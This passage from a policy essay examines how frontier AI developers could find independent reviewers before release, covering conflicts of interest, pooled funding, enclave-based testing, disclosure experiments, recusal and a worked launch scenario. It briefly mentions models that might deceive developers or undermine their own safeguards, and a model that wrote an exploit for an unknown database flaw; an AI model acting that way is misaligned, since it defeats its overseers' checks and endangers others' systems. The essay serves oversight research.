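Government institutes also don't always add to the supply of experts, because they hire some of the same evaluators. Their contracts can change who pays those evaluators without increasing their number. SecureBio, which employs biologists, has won a contract from CAISI and belongs to a group led by the nonprofit FAR.AI that will spend three years developing tests for the European Commission.

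More governments could take part. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore as well as Britain and the United States. Membership doesn't show that an institute can test a frontier model, and the nine members other than the United States could lose access if the US government blocked it again.

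Either institute would easily meet the three conditions in the September letter, so a developer that can send its model to one of them can't claim that every possible *evaluator* has a disqualifying tie. Finding someone without such a tie who will *approve* a model is harder, because the British institute has said that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

### Rivals, academics and mixed panels

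In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests. The praise for o3 is fairly good evidence because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest.

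The pilot showed that rivals can cooperate and have the skill to test each other's models. However, the models were already public, so it was not a release review. Before a launch, a developer would have to show its newest model to a rival with a strong motive to copy it. Two companies that regularly review each other might also be lenient, since each would soon be reviewed by the other. Anthropic and OpenAI would also both prefer the public to think frontier models are safe.

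Academics are more independent of any one launch, and tenure protects some of them from losing their jobs over an unpopular finding. But few have the computing power or staff to test a frontier model quickly, and those who want access or a later job at a developer have conflicts of interest too. They may be more useful for checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which an expert in statistics or virology could do without having worked on AI. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. This kind of criticism may therefore be as valuable as another round of tests.

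A panel could combine reviewers whose ties bias them in opposite directions, such as an employee of the developer and an employee of a rival, with an untied chair. In the earlier invented figures, the developer's employee approves 98% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, and an untied reviewer approves 90% and 20%. If the rival's employee approves 50% and 10%, the three reviewers' mistakes are independent, and the majority decides, the panel approves 94% of safe models and about 18% of unsafe ones.

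A panel of an employee, a rival and an untied chair is slightly better than an untied reviewer alone. Most of the time the employee and the rival cancel each other out and the chair decides, so the panel still needs one untied person, but finding one for each release would be much easier than finding a whole team. The panel could fail if the chair depends on the developer for access, or if the rival and the developer both want a lenient standard for the industry.

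### Changing who pays and who chooses

With pooled funding, developers would no longer pay their reviewers directly. Tech Policy Press suggested in July 2025 that each large developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Six developers would therefore provide $60 million to $300 million, which is comparable to METR's recent fundraising or several times larger. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and replace the assessors after a set period.

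The German inspection associations known as TÜV inspired the proposal. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. They had a strong reason to want honest inspections, because a faulty boiler could destroy the owner's property and the association insured against the loss. AI developers have less reason, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. A fund financed by developers could favour them as a group even if it owed nothing to any one of them.

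Government money would avoid that problem but add the political pressures that the institutes face. Donations also have drawbacks. METR refuses money from AI companies, but El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* lists among its funders Schmidt Sciences, a charity co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Someone as strict as Bak-Coleman would want to know about Schmidt's investments before calling METR free of industry ties.

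Who chooses the reviewer may matter more than who pays. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The assigned auditors in Gujarat were far more accurate than those the factories chose, although they were also paid better and had their work checked. Assignment needs no new fund, but developers have to agree to accept the reviewer they are given, or a law has to make them.

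Licensing alone wouldn't make reviewers independent of developers. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom proposed licensed verification bodies, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" without government oversight. That is a good reason to let a regulator revoke licences. But Fathom describes its proposal as a marketplace, and if developers can choose among the licensed bodies, they can still pick the friendliest one. A regulator could instead assign a body, either at random or from those with time available.

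A standing roster of reviewers would speed up assignments. The organisation running it would check members' ties in advance, negotiate confidentiality terms, and record when each member is free. A developer could then get a suitable reviewer within days instead of starting a search shortly before launch. Developers would have to tell the organisation about planned releases early enough to reserve reviewers.

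| Change | What it removes | What remains | Likely time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing roster | Delays over contracts and background checks | The developer's choice, unless someone else assigns members | A few months |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer's power to pick a lenient reviewer | Dependence on the developer for access | Months if voluntary; probably 2028 or later by law |
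| Pooled fund | Direct payment by one developer | The developers' shared interest in leniency | About a year after they agree |
| Government funding | Dependence on developers' fees | Political pressure | About a year to build a team |
| Tests that hide each side's secrets | The need to reveal test questions or model weights | The developer's power to refuse | Possible now for small models; a year or more for the largest |

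The times are rough guesses. Illinois and California both allowed until 2028 for their new laws on auditors and verification bodies, so a new assignment law would probably not work sooner. The pooled fund could start faster, but reaching agreement may be the slowest part. Fourteen months after the proposal appeared, Anthropic said there was still no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

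### Testing Gemini without sharing secrets

Secrecy is another obstacle to finding reviewers. An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers normally has to reveal her questions. She could keep them private by running the model herself, but the developer would then have to give her the weights, which are extremely valuable.

AVERI, the institute that Brundage runs, tested another method with Google in the summer of 2026. The test used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. Google put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite into the enclave, and AVERI put in encrypted questions that nobody had used before. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran, and the hardware gave them evidence that the running code was the code they had approved. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

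Google also wanted to keep some of its own code secret, but hidden code might have copied AVERI's questions and sent them out. The design limited the hidden code to an approved list of operations, none of which could reach the network, so an evaluator could accept code she couldn't read. According to the technical report, as summarised by MINT Research, this added less than 5% to the computation. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort.

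The pilot did not fully follow its design. Google's engineers couldn't make all their code fit the rules in time, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Google's services also signed and verified the evidence about what was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was small enough to fit on a single chip and had been public for about a year. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public saw no safety score.

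AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and several other developers. Its method doesn't remove that tie, and Google could have refused to take part. But the method could weaken a developer's main objection to some independent reviewers, because a foreign government could test a model without getting the weights, and a rival could submit difficult questions without learning how the model works.

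Progress has been fairly slow. In 2024, the British institute and Anthropic took part in a demonstration that used five sample questions and GPT-2, a model from 2019. Two years later the method worked on a small commercial model. The method's developers next want to link several machines, which the largest models would need. A list of written questions is also much easier to seal in an enclave than a test in which an AI agent spends days trying to break into a network.

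### Which claims of unavailability hold

For hacking, a developer would struggle to show that no qualified outsider can be found. Many people outside AI companies know how to break into computers, and both the British institute and commercial firms have tested recent models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes how Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote a program to exploit it. Irregular does business with AI developers, so its report is better evidence that outside testers are skilled than that they are independent. But a developer that gives the British or American institute a month's notice can probably get a competent test from people it doesn't pay. A company could fairly claim that no qualified outsider was available if Washington had forbidden it to use the British institute and the American one was too busy.

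Untainted reviewers are harder to find in biology because few people understand both dangerous pathogens and AI models. SecureBio seems to have the skills and is growing, and judging by its stated policies, it meets the letter's conditions. Two or three large releases in the same month could still be more than it and the government institutes can review. A developer could then truthfully say that nobody was free, though only for that month. If SecureBio was available but the developer gave it only four days, the developer would have caused the shortage.

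The claim is strongest for loss of control, where a reviewer has to judge whether a model might deceive its developer or undermine its own safeguards. The methods are new, much of the evidence is inside the companies, and many of the leading experts have worked for a developer or alongside one. METR and Apollo can do some of this work. They meet the letter's three conditions for being untied, or come close, but they might fail a stricter test that also counts donors, access and earlier joint research. By that test, there may be no qualified team available today for a full review of this risk.

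Access often limits a review more than the supply of reviewers does. thezvi points out that METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to a narrower one. A developer that has turned down a larger review can't convincingly say that nobody could do it. OpenAI would have to show that METR's ties were too close for the larger review, which is awkward when it had just chosen METR to do part of it.

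An urgent fix for a model already in use is different, because there can be a real shortage of independent reviewers whatever the level of risk. The developer may learn of a flaw on a Monday and need to correct it by Wednesday, and there is currently no standing roster of independent experts it could call that quickly. If developers agreed to keep a few such experts on call, they could have a roster within months. The claim that no independent reviewer is available would then hold only for fixes needed within hours or so specialised that nobody on call understood them.

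## Which conditions could make a conflicted approval acceptable

A developer that relies on a reviewer with a conflict of interest can limit the damage by having the reviewer disclose the conflict, withdraw from part of the decision, or work under someone else's supervision. Disclosure is the easiest of these and probably the most common, but in several experiments it made advice worse.

### How disclosure can backfire

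*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Students acting as estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and guessed the value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but the rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For about half of these conflicted advisers, a notice in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed how they were paid.

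The six jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results for all 147 students.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
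| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators seemed to become more sceptical, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The advisers' suggestions rose by $4, while the gap between those suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by about $2.50, which could have been chance.

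The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck. Students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice moved their average closer to the true value. Their individual guesses were still further off than without disclosure.

To avoid this problem, Cain and his colleagues ran another experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of local houses from detailed information. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds, so she could lose the estimator's trust. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to disclose it in their own handwriting suggested about $255,000. Disclosure increased the exaggeration by roughly 60%.

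Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two explanations for why advisers give more biased advice when they disclose a conflict of interest. An adviser may feel that exaggeration is fair once she has warned the other person, which psychologists call moral licensing. Or she may expect the other person to discount her advice, and exaggerate to compensate. Sunita Sah repeated their main experiment in 2019 and also found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed the conflict, with little or no sign that recipients discounted it more.

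Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias if advisers can gain a bad reputation, if recipients can punish them, or if their profession has strong norms about putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that much of the advice in those experiments was provably false, so disclosure helped people catch liars. They expect it to help much less when a biased adviser sincerely believes what she says. Cain is defending his own results, but the reply fits AI evaluation well. A lenient evaluator usually believes her report, and there is no known answer to check it against afterwards. Reputation and penalties would restrain her only if someone re-checked her work.

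Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is less reassuring for AI because an evaluator's client is usually the developer, so competition for clients could reward leniency.

### What readers do with a disclosure

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. In one of six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, participants chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Most advisers with a financial interest in the worse lottery recommended it. Disclosing this interest raised the share of participants who chose the worse lottery from 52% to 81%. They trusted the advice less but didn't want to deprive the adviser of her reward. In a later experiment, compliance fell from 84% to 52% when a third party disclosed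 the conflict instead of the adviser.

A stranger reading a system card will hardly feel this pressure, but a director who has to question the company's head of safety in person might, particularly if the head of safety has just admitted that her bonus depends on the launch. It would be better if the board's secretary circulated a list of conflicts of interest before the meeting.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students guessed figures such as the American population after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to guess too high, or too low, but it made no significant difference. Professionals can have the same difficulty. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) cites a trial in which doctors relied on summaries of drug studies about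 equally whether or not the summary disclosed a conflict.

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed economists and members of the American public, who reacted much more strongly than the doctors did. On average, a conflict of interest reduced their trust in a paper's findings by 28%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctors' behaviour, because the survey asked people directly how the conflict changed their minds, and few readers of a system card will stop to ask themselves that.

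The survey is more useful for showing which facts readers care about. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44%. But trust fell by 52% when a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, and rose by 12% when the company had given up that right. Readers can be wrong about which ties cause the most bias, but they want to know who could change the text. OpenAI's power to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore probably more important to disclose than the value of METR's free tokens.

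Robertson repeated the coin experiment online, using simulated advice based on the original results. Disclosure improved people's guesses when they could also consult an adviser without a conflict. Having such an adviser affected their accuracy more than anything else he tested. Conflicted advice was often accurate, and in those cases disclosing the conflict could make guesses worse because people discounted good advice. Disclosure is therefore most useful alongside a second opinion from someone without a conflict, which a developer lacks if it has to rely on a conflicted reviewer.

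### What a useful disclosure contains

A disclosure should cover every tie that could affect the reviewer's judgement, including past jobs, free access, and other business, with rough amounts and dates. It should also show whether each tie favours the release or opposes it. A sentence such as "the evaluator received compensation from the developer" is too vague to be of much use. Readers also need to know how long the review lasted, what access the developer refused, and whether the developer could edit or block the report.

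Even with all this, readers would have to guess how much the ties changed the result. A reviewer can reduce the guesswork by showing how much her conclusion depends on lenient choices. For example, if a model scores 12% on a hacking test when partial successes count as failures and 31% when they count as successes, the report should give both figures.

The executive who approves the release, the board, and any government body involved should get the list of the reviewer's ties when the developer appoints her, while there is still time to replace her. They should get her findings, along with the terms and limits of the review, before the decision. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full audit report to boards, executives, and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Businesses that will rely on the approval need at least the summary by launch day.

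If a law requires the disclosure, it may help to say so in the disclosure. In an experiment reported in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, people discounted advice more when advisers added that the law had forced them to disclose. The paper attributes this at least partly to lower trust, since an adviser who seems to disclose voluntarily looks more honest.

### Full and partial recusal

Once people know about a tie, they can ask the reviewer to withdraw. A fully recused reviewer takes no part in the decision, which rules out voting, drafting the report, attending the meetings, and discussing the model privately with the remaining reviewers. Partial recusal can be limited to a subject or a role. A reviewer whose husband built the model's biological safeguards could still review its hacking abilities. An engineer with shares could run tests and answer questions but leave before the panel decides.

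Partial recusal could also let a reviewer object but not approve. A judge can't withdraw from only one of the possible verdicts, because that would be unfair to one side. But hearing an employee's objection usually costs no more than a delay while someone else examines the problem, and full recusal would throw away the most informative thing she can contribute. (For a reviewer who works for a rival, the rule should be the reverse.)

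A rule also has to specify which ties require withdrawal. Virelli wrote *Recusal in Administrative Adjudication* for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. The study covers officials who decide cases, such as claims for benefits, inside government agencies. These officials often hear cases in which their own agency is a party, so their position is fairly close to that of a developer's own safety panel.

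Virelli found no general recusal standard for agency adjudicators. The rules for judges don't apply to them, and many agencies had either no written rule or one that gave little guidance. Other laws protected people reasonably well against actual bias, but did much less about the appearance of bias. The government's ethics rules mainly covered money and relationships rather than personal hostility or prejudgement. Virelli recommends that each agency write rules to suit its own work.

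A developer that copied only the financial rules would leave similar gaps. It would exclude an engineer with a small shareholding, but it would still allow an executive who had promised customers a launch date, or an outside expert who had said before seeing any results that no such model should ever be released.

Neither the reviewer nor the developer should rule on a challenge to the reviewer's impartiality. People tend to underestimate their own bias, and a developer could remove a strict reviewer by alleging a conflict, much as Enron got rid of its strictest auditor by complaining about him. The developer could also create the conflict by offering her a job. A chair with no conflict of interest, or the organisation that runs a roster of reviewers, could decide within two or three days and publish brief reasons. If the developer created the conflict during the review, the reviewer should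 normally be able to stay once she has turned down the offer.

Recusal doesn't work when everyone on the panel has the same conflict. If all five members of an employee panel own shares, replacing one with another employee who owns shares leaves the conflict in place. The five are also not well placed to rule on challenges to each other. If they all withdraw, an executive who probably owns many more shares makes the decision without their advice. The developer then has to find an outsider, remove the tie, or accept the conflict and add other safeguards. It can remove some ties quickly, for instance by making the panel's bonuses independent of the launch, but the members would still depend on the company for their salaries.

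### Conditions before the reviewer starts

The first condition is that someone other than the developer or the reviewer should decide whether a conflicted reviewer is necessary. The developer wants to launch and the reviewer may want the work, so both have a reason to find that nobody else is available. A committee of the company's board could make the decision now, but its members may own shares. An association of evaluators knows who is free, but its members have an interest in the answer. A government institute would be the best choice if it could answer within a few days and resist political pressure.

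Whoever decides whether to accept a conflicted approval needs a record of the developer's search for an evaluator without a conflict. The developer should list whom it asked and when, how much time and access it offered, and why each evaluator declined. This guards against the developer creating the shortage itself, for instance by offering every evaluator only four days. Evaluators should also be able to add their own account of why they refused. Meeting this condition takes almost no effort, so a developer that won't accept it is probably hiding something.

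The approval should also have a narrow scope. A reviewer who has checked whether a model helps with hacking hasn't shown that it is safe in biology, but readers may assume that "approved" covers everything. The approval should specify the model version, the risks the reviewer examined, and the customers who may use the model.

But the developer can abuse this condition by leaving the questions that worry it most out of the review. thezvi notes that METR had asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, before they agreed on a narrower assignment. Whoever decides whether a conflicted approval is necessary should also approve the scope of the review, and the report should list what the reviewer asked to examine but could not.

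### Conditions during the review

Reviewers' right to publish guards against a developer that buries bad results and advertises good ones. It should let each panel member publish a dissent without the others' permission. Otherwise a four-to-one vote may look unanimous. For employees, this right is worth little unless the company also promises not to punish them for using it.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. A fixed period of five business days, with the company's comments printed next to the report, would provide that. The company may need longer if publishing a finding would help criminals exploit a flaw it hasn't fixed yet, but then the report should state on launch day that a finding has been withheld.

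Having a second reviewer re-check the tests is the best protection against leniency that the first reviewer doesn't notice in herself. If the first reviewer has softened ten results and the second repeats a random fifth of the tests, as the checkers did in Gujarat, there is an 89% chance that she repeats at least one of the softened ones (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With three softened results, the chance is about 49%. The second reviewer has to choose the tests herself, and she needs the original records as well as the report.

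The second reviewer shouldn't have the same tie as the first, or she may be lenient about the same results. If the two reviewers honestly disagree, the stricter result should stand until they can explain the difference, because the first reviewer's tie favours the release.

### Conditions after the approval

Staged release limits the damage from a wrong approval by giving the model to a small group first. How much people learn from the first stage depends on how common the problem is and how much the model is used. Suppose a flaw causes a serious incident once in every 50,000 sessions. If 1,000 customers each use the model ten times a day for two weeks, there is a 94% chance of at least one incident in their 140,000 sessions. With only 100 customers, the chance is about 24%, so two weeks without an incident would be weak evidence that the model was safe.

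The users in the first stage also have to resemble those in the second. Carefully chosen businesses are unlikely to ask for help with a biological weapon, so a stage that includes only them would reveal almost nothing about that danger, however long it lasted. Customers must also be able to report incidents to someone besides the developer.

An expiry date guards against a temporary approval becoming permanent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A conflicted reviewer's approval should lapse under the same condition, and also on a fixed date soon after a reviewer without the conflict becomes available.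 The developer would then have a reason to book that reviewer instead of renewing the exception.

These conditions matter little if nobody can stop the release. When the approval for a model with millions of users expires, the expiry has little effect unless the developer must then restrict the model. Someone with no stake in the launch should be able to suspend access, and the developer should agree in advance on what would trigger a suspension, such as a confirmed break-in or a failed re-check. That person must also be reachable at weekends and able to see the monitoring records without asking the company. A board could give this power to one director who owns no shares. This would be weaker than a regulator with legal authority, because the board could take the power back, but it could start within weeks.

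If a developer would accept only two of these conditions, a second reviewer and a power to halt would probably do the most good, because they give someone else a chance to find a mistake and a way to act on it. The record of the search and the ruling on necessity don't make the review itself more accurate.

### A launch in 15 business days

An invented case shows how the conditions work together. On Monday 1 March 2027, an American developer starts looking for a reviewer for a new model, which it wants to release publicly on Monday 22 March, 15 business days later. The model is better at breaking into computer networks than any model on the market. The developer has four candidates. Unlike most real evaluators, all four are willing to give an approval if they are satisfied.

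| Candidate | Main tie | Available from | Review finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of five employees | Salaries and shares | 1 March | 12 March |
| Consultancy | Fees; it also sells the developer's products | 1 March | 19 March |
| Nonprofit | Depends on free access to the developer's models | 8 March | 2 April |
| Government institute | None to the developer | 12 April | 7 May |

The nonprofit and the institute each want 20 business days, in line with AEF-1. The developer can therefore launch on 22 March only if it relies on the employees or the consultancy.

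Someone who would *exclude tied reviewers* rejects both, though both may still test the model and raise objections. If she uses the three conditions in the September letter, the nonprofit qualifies, and the developer can launch on 5 April if the nonprofit approves. If she thinks dependence on free access disqualifies a reviewer, she waits for the institute, and the earliest launch is 10 May. She could in principle accept a launch on 22 March labelled as unreviewed, but a label wouldn't protect the companies whose networks the model might attack.

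Someone who accepts a *necessity exception* reaches the same dates, because the exception doesn't apply. A qualified reviewer without a disqualifying tie is available within six weeks at most, and nobody is in danger while the model stays unreleased. The search would also count against the developer, which began looking three weeks before the launch although it must have known for months that the model was coming.

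Someone who *grades ties* bars the employee panel from approving and the consultancy from leading the review. One of the consultancy's specialists could run a narrow technical test if the report disclosed her employer's other business. The nonprofit leads, but its approval comes with conditions because its dependence on access is a moderate tie. On 5 April it could approve access for 1,000 customers whose identity the developer has checked. The institute would re-check a sample of the results from 12 April, and the general launch would follow on 10 May if they held up. The nonprofit's approval would lapse on 14 May if the institute had not finished by then.

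In this case, grading ties is stricter than the milder form of exclusion. Once the nonprofit has met the letter's conditions, someone who only wants to exclude tied reviewers has no further questions about its independence and can allow a general launch on 5 April, but someone who grades ties still worries about the free access and wants a second opinion before the launch.

Nobody suitable can approve the model by 22 March under any of the three views. The developer could still launch it without claiming an approval, unless a law or the company's own rules give someone the power to stop the launch.

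### If the release is an urgent fix

Now suppose the release planned for 22 March fixes a safety flaw in a model already in public use, and criminals are using that flaw to break into three companies a week. The candidates and their starting dates stay the same, but a reviewer has to check only whether the fix works and whether it weakens another safeguard, which takes 10 business days instead of 20. The nonprofit can finish on 19 March and the institute on 23 April.

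| View | New model | Urgent fix |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, by the letter's conditions | Nonprofit approves; launch on 5 April | Nonprofit approves; release on 22 March |
| Exclusion, counting free access as disqualifying | Institute approves; launch on 10 May | Release on 22 March, labelled as not independently approved; institute reviews it by 23 April |
| Necessity exception, if free access is disqualifying | No exception; launch on 10 May | Exception for the nonprofit; release on 22 March |
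| Graded ties | Limited access on 5 April; general launch on 10 May | Nonprofit approves with conditions; release on 22 March |

Waiting for the institute would now delay the fix by five weeks, until 26 April, and allow about 15 more break-ins. If the nonprofit wrongly passed one faulty fix in ten, and a faulty fix led to 60 extra break-ins before anyone noticed, relying on the nonprofit would lead to six extra break-ins on average. Whoever decides whether an exception is necessary should first ask the institute to postpone its other work, since six weeks may be its ordinary waiting time rather than its fastest.

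The exception covers only the nonprofit, because it has the weakest tie of the reviewers who can finish in time. Urgency alone doesn't make the consultancy or the employee panel acceptable. The employees who wrote the correction should explain it to the nonprofit, but they don't approve it. The approval lapses on 30 April, a week after the institute's check is due.

Some of the conditions also have to change. The staged release shrinks from five weeks to a day or two, because every customer outside the first stage still has the flaw. The re-check happens after the release instead of before it. The nonprofit may have to delay publishing the technical details until customers have the fix, because publishing them earlier would help attackers. Withdrawing a faulty fix would bring back the original flaw, so the person with the power to halt the release needs another option, such as switching off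 the affected feature.

With 15 business days available, even an emergency doesn't require the employees' approval. That would change if the fix were ready on Wednesday 3 March, before the nonprofit could start. Someone who accepts the necessity exception could then let the panel approve the fix temporarily, until the nonprofit had checked it on 19 March. Someone who excludes reviewers with ties to the company would let the developer release it the same day, but only with a statement that nobody outside the company had checked it. Customers would get the same fix at the same time either way, but only the second release would come with a statement showing them how little it had been checked.
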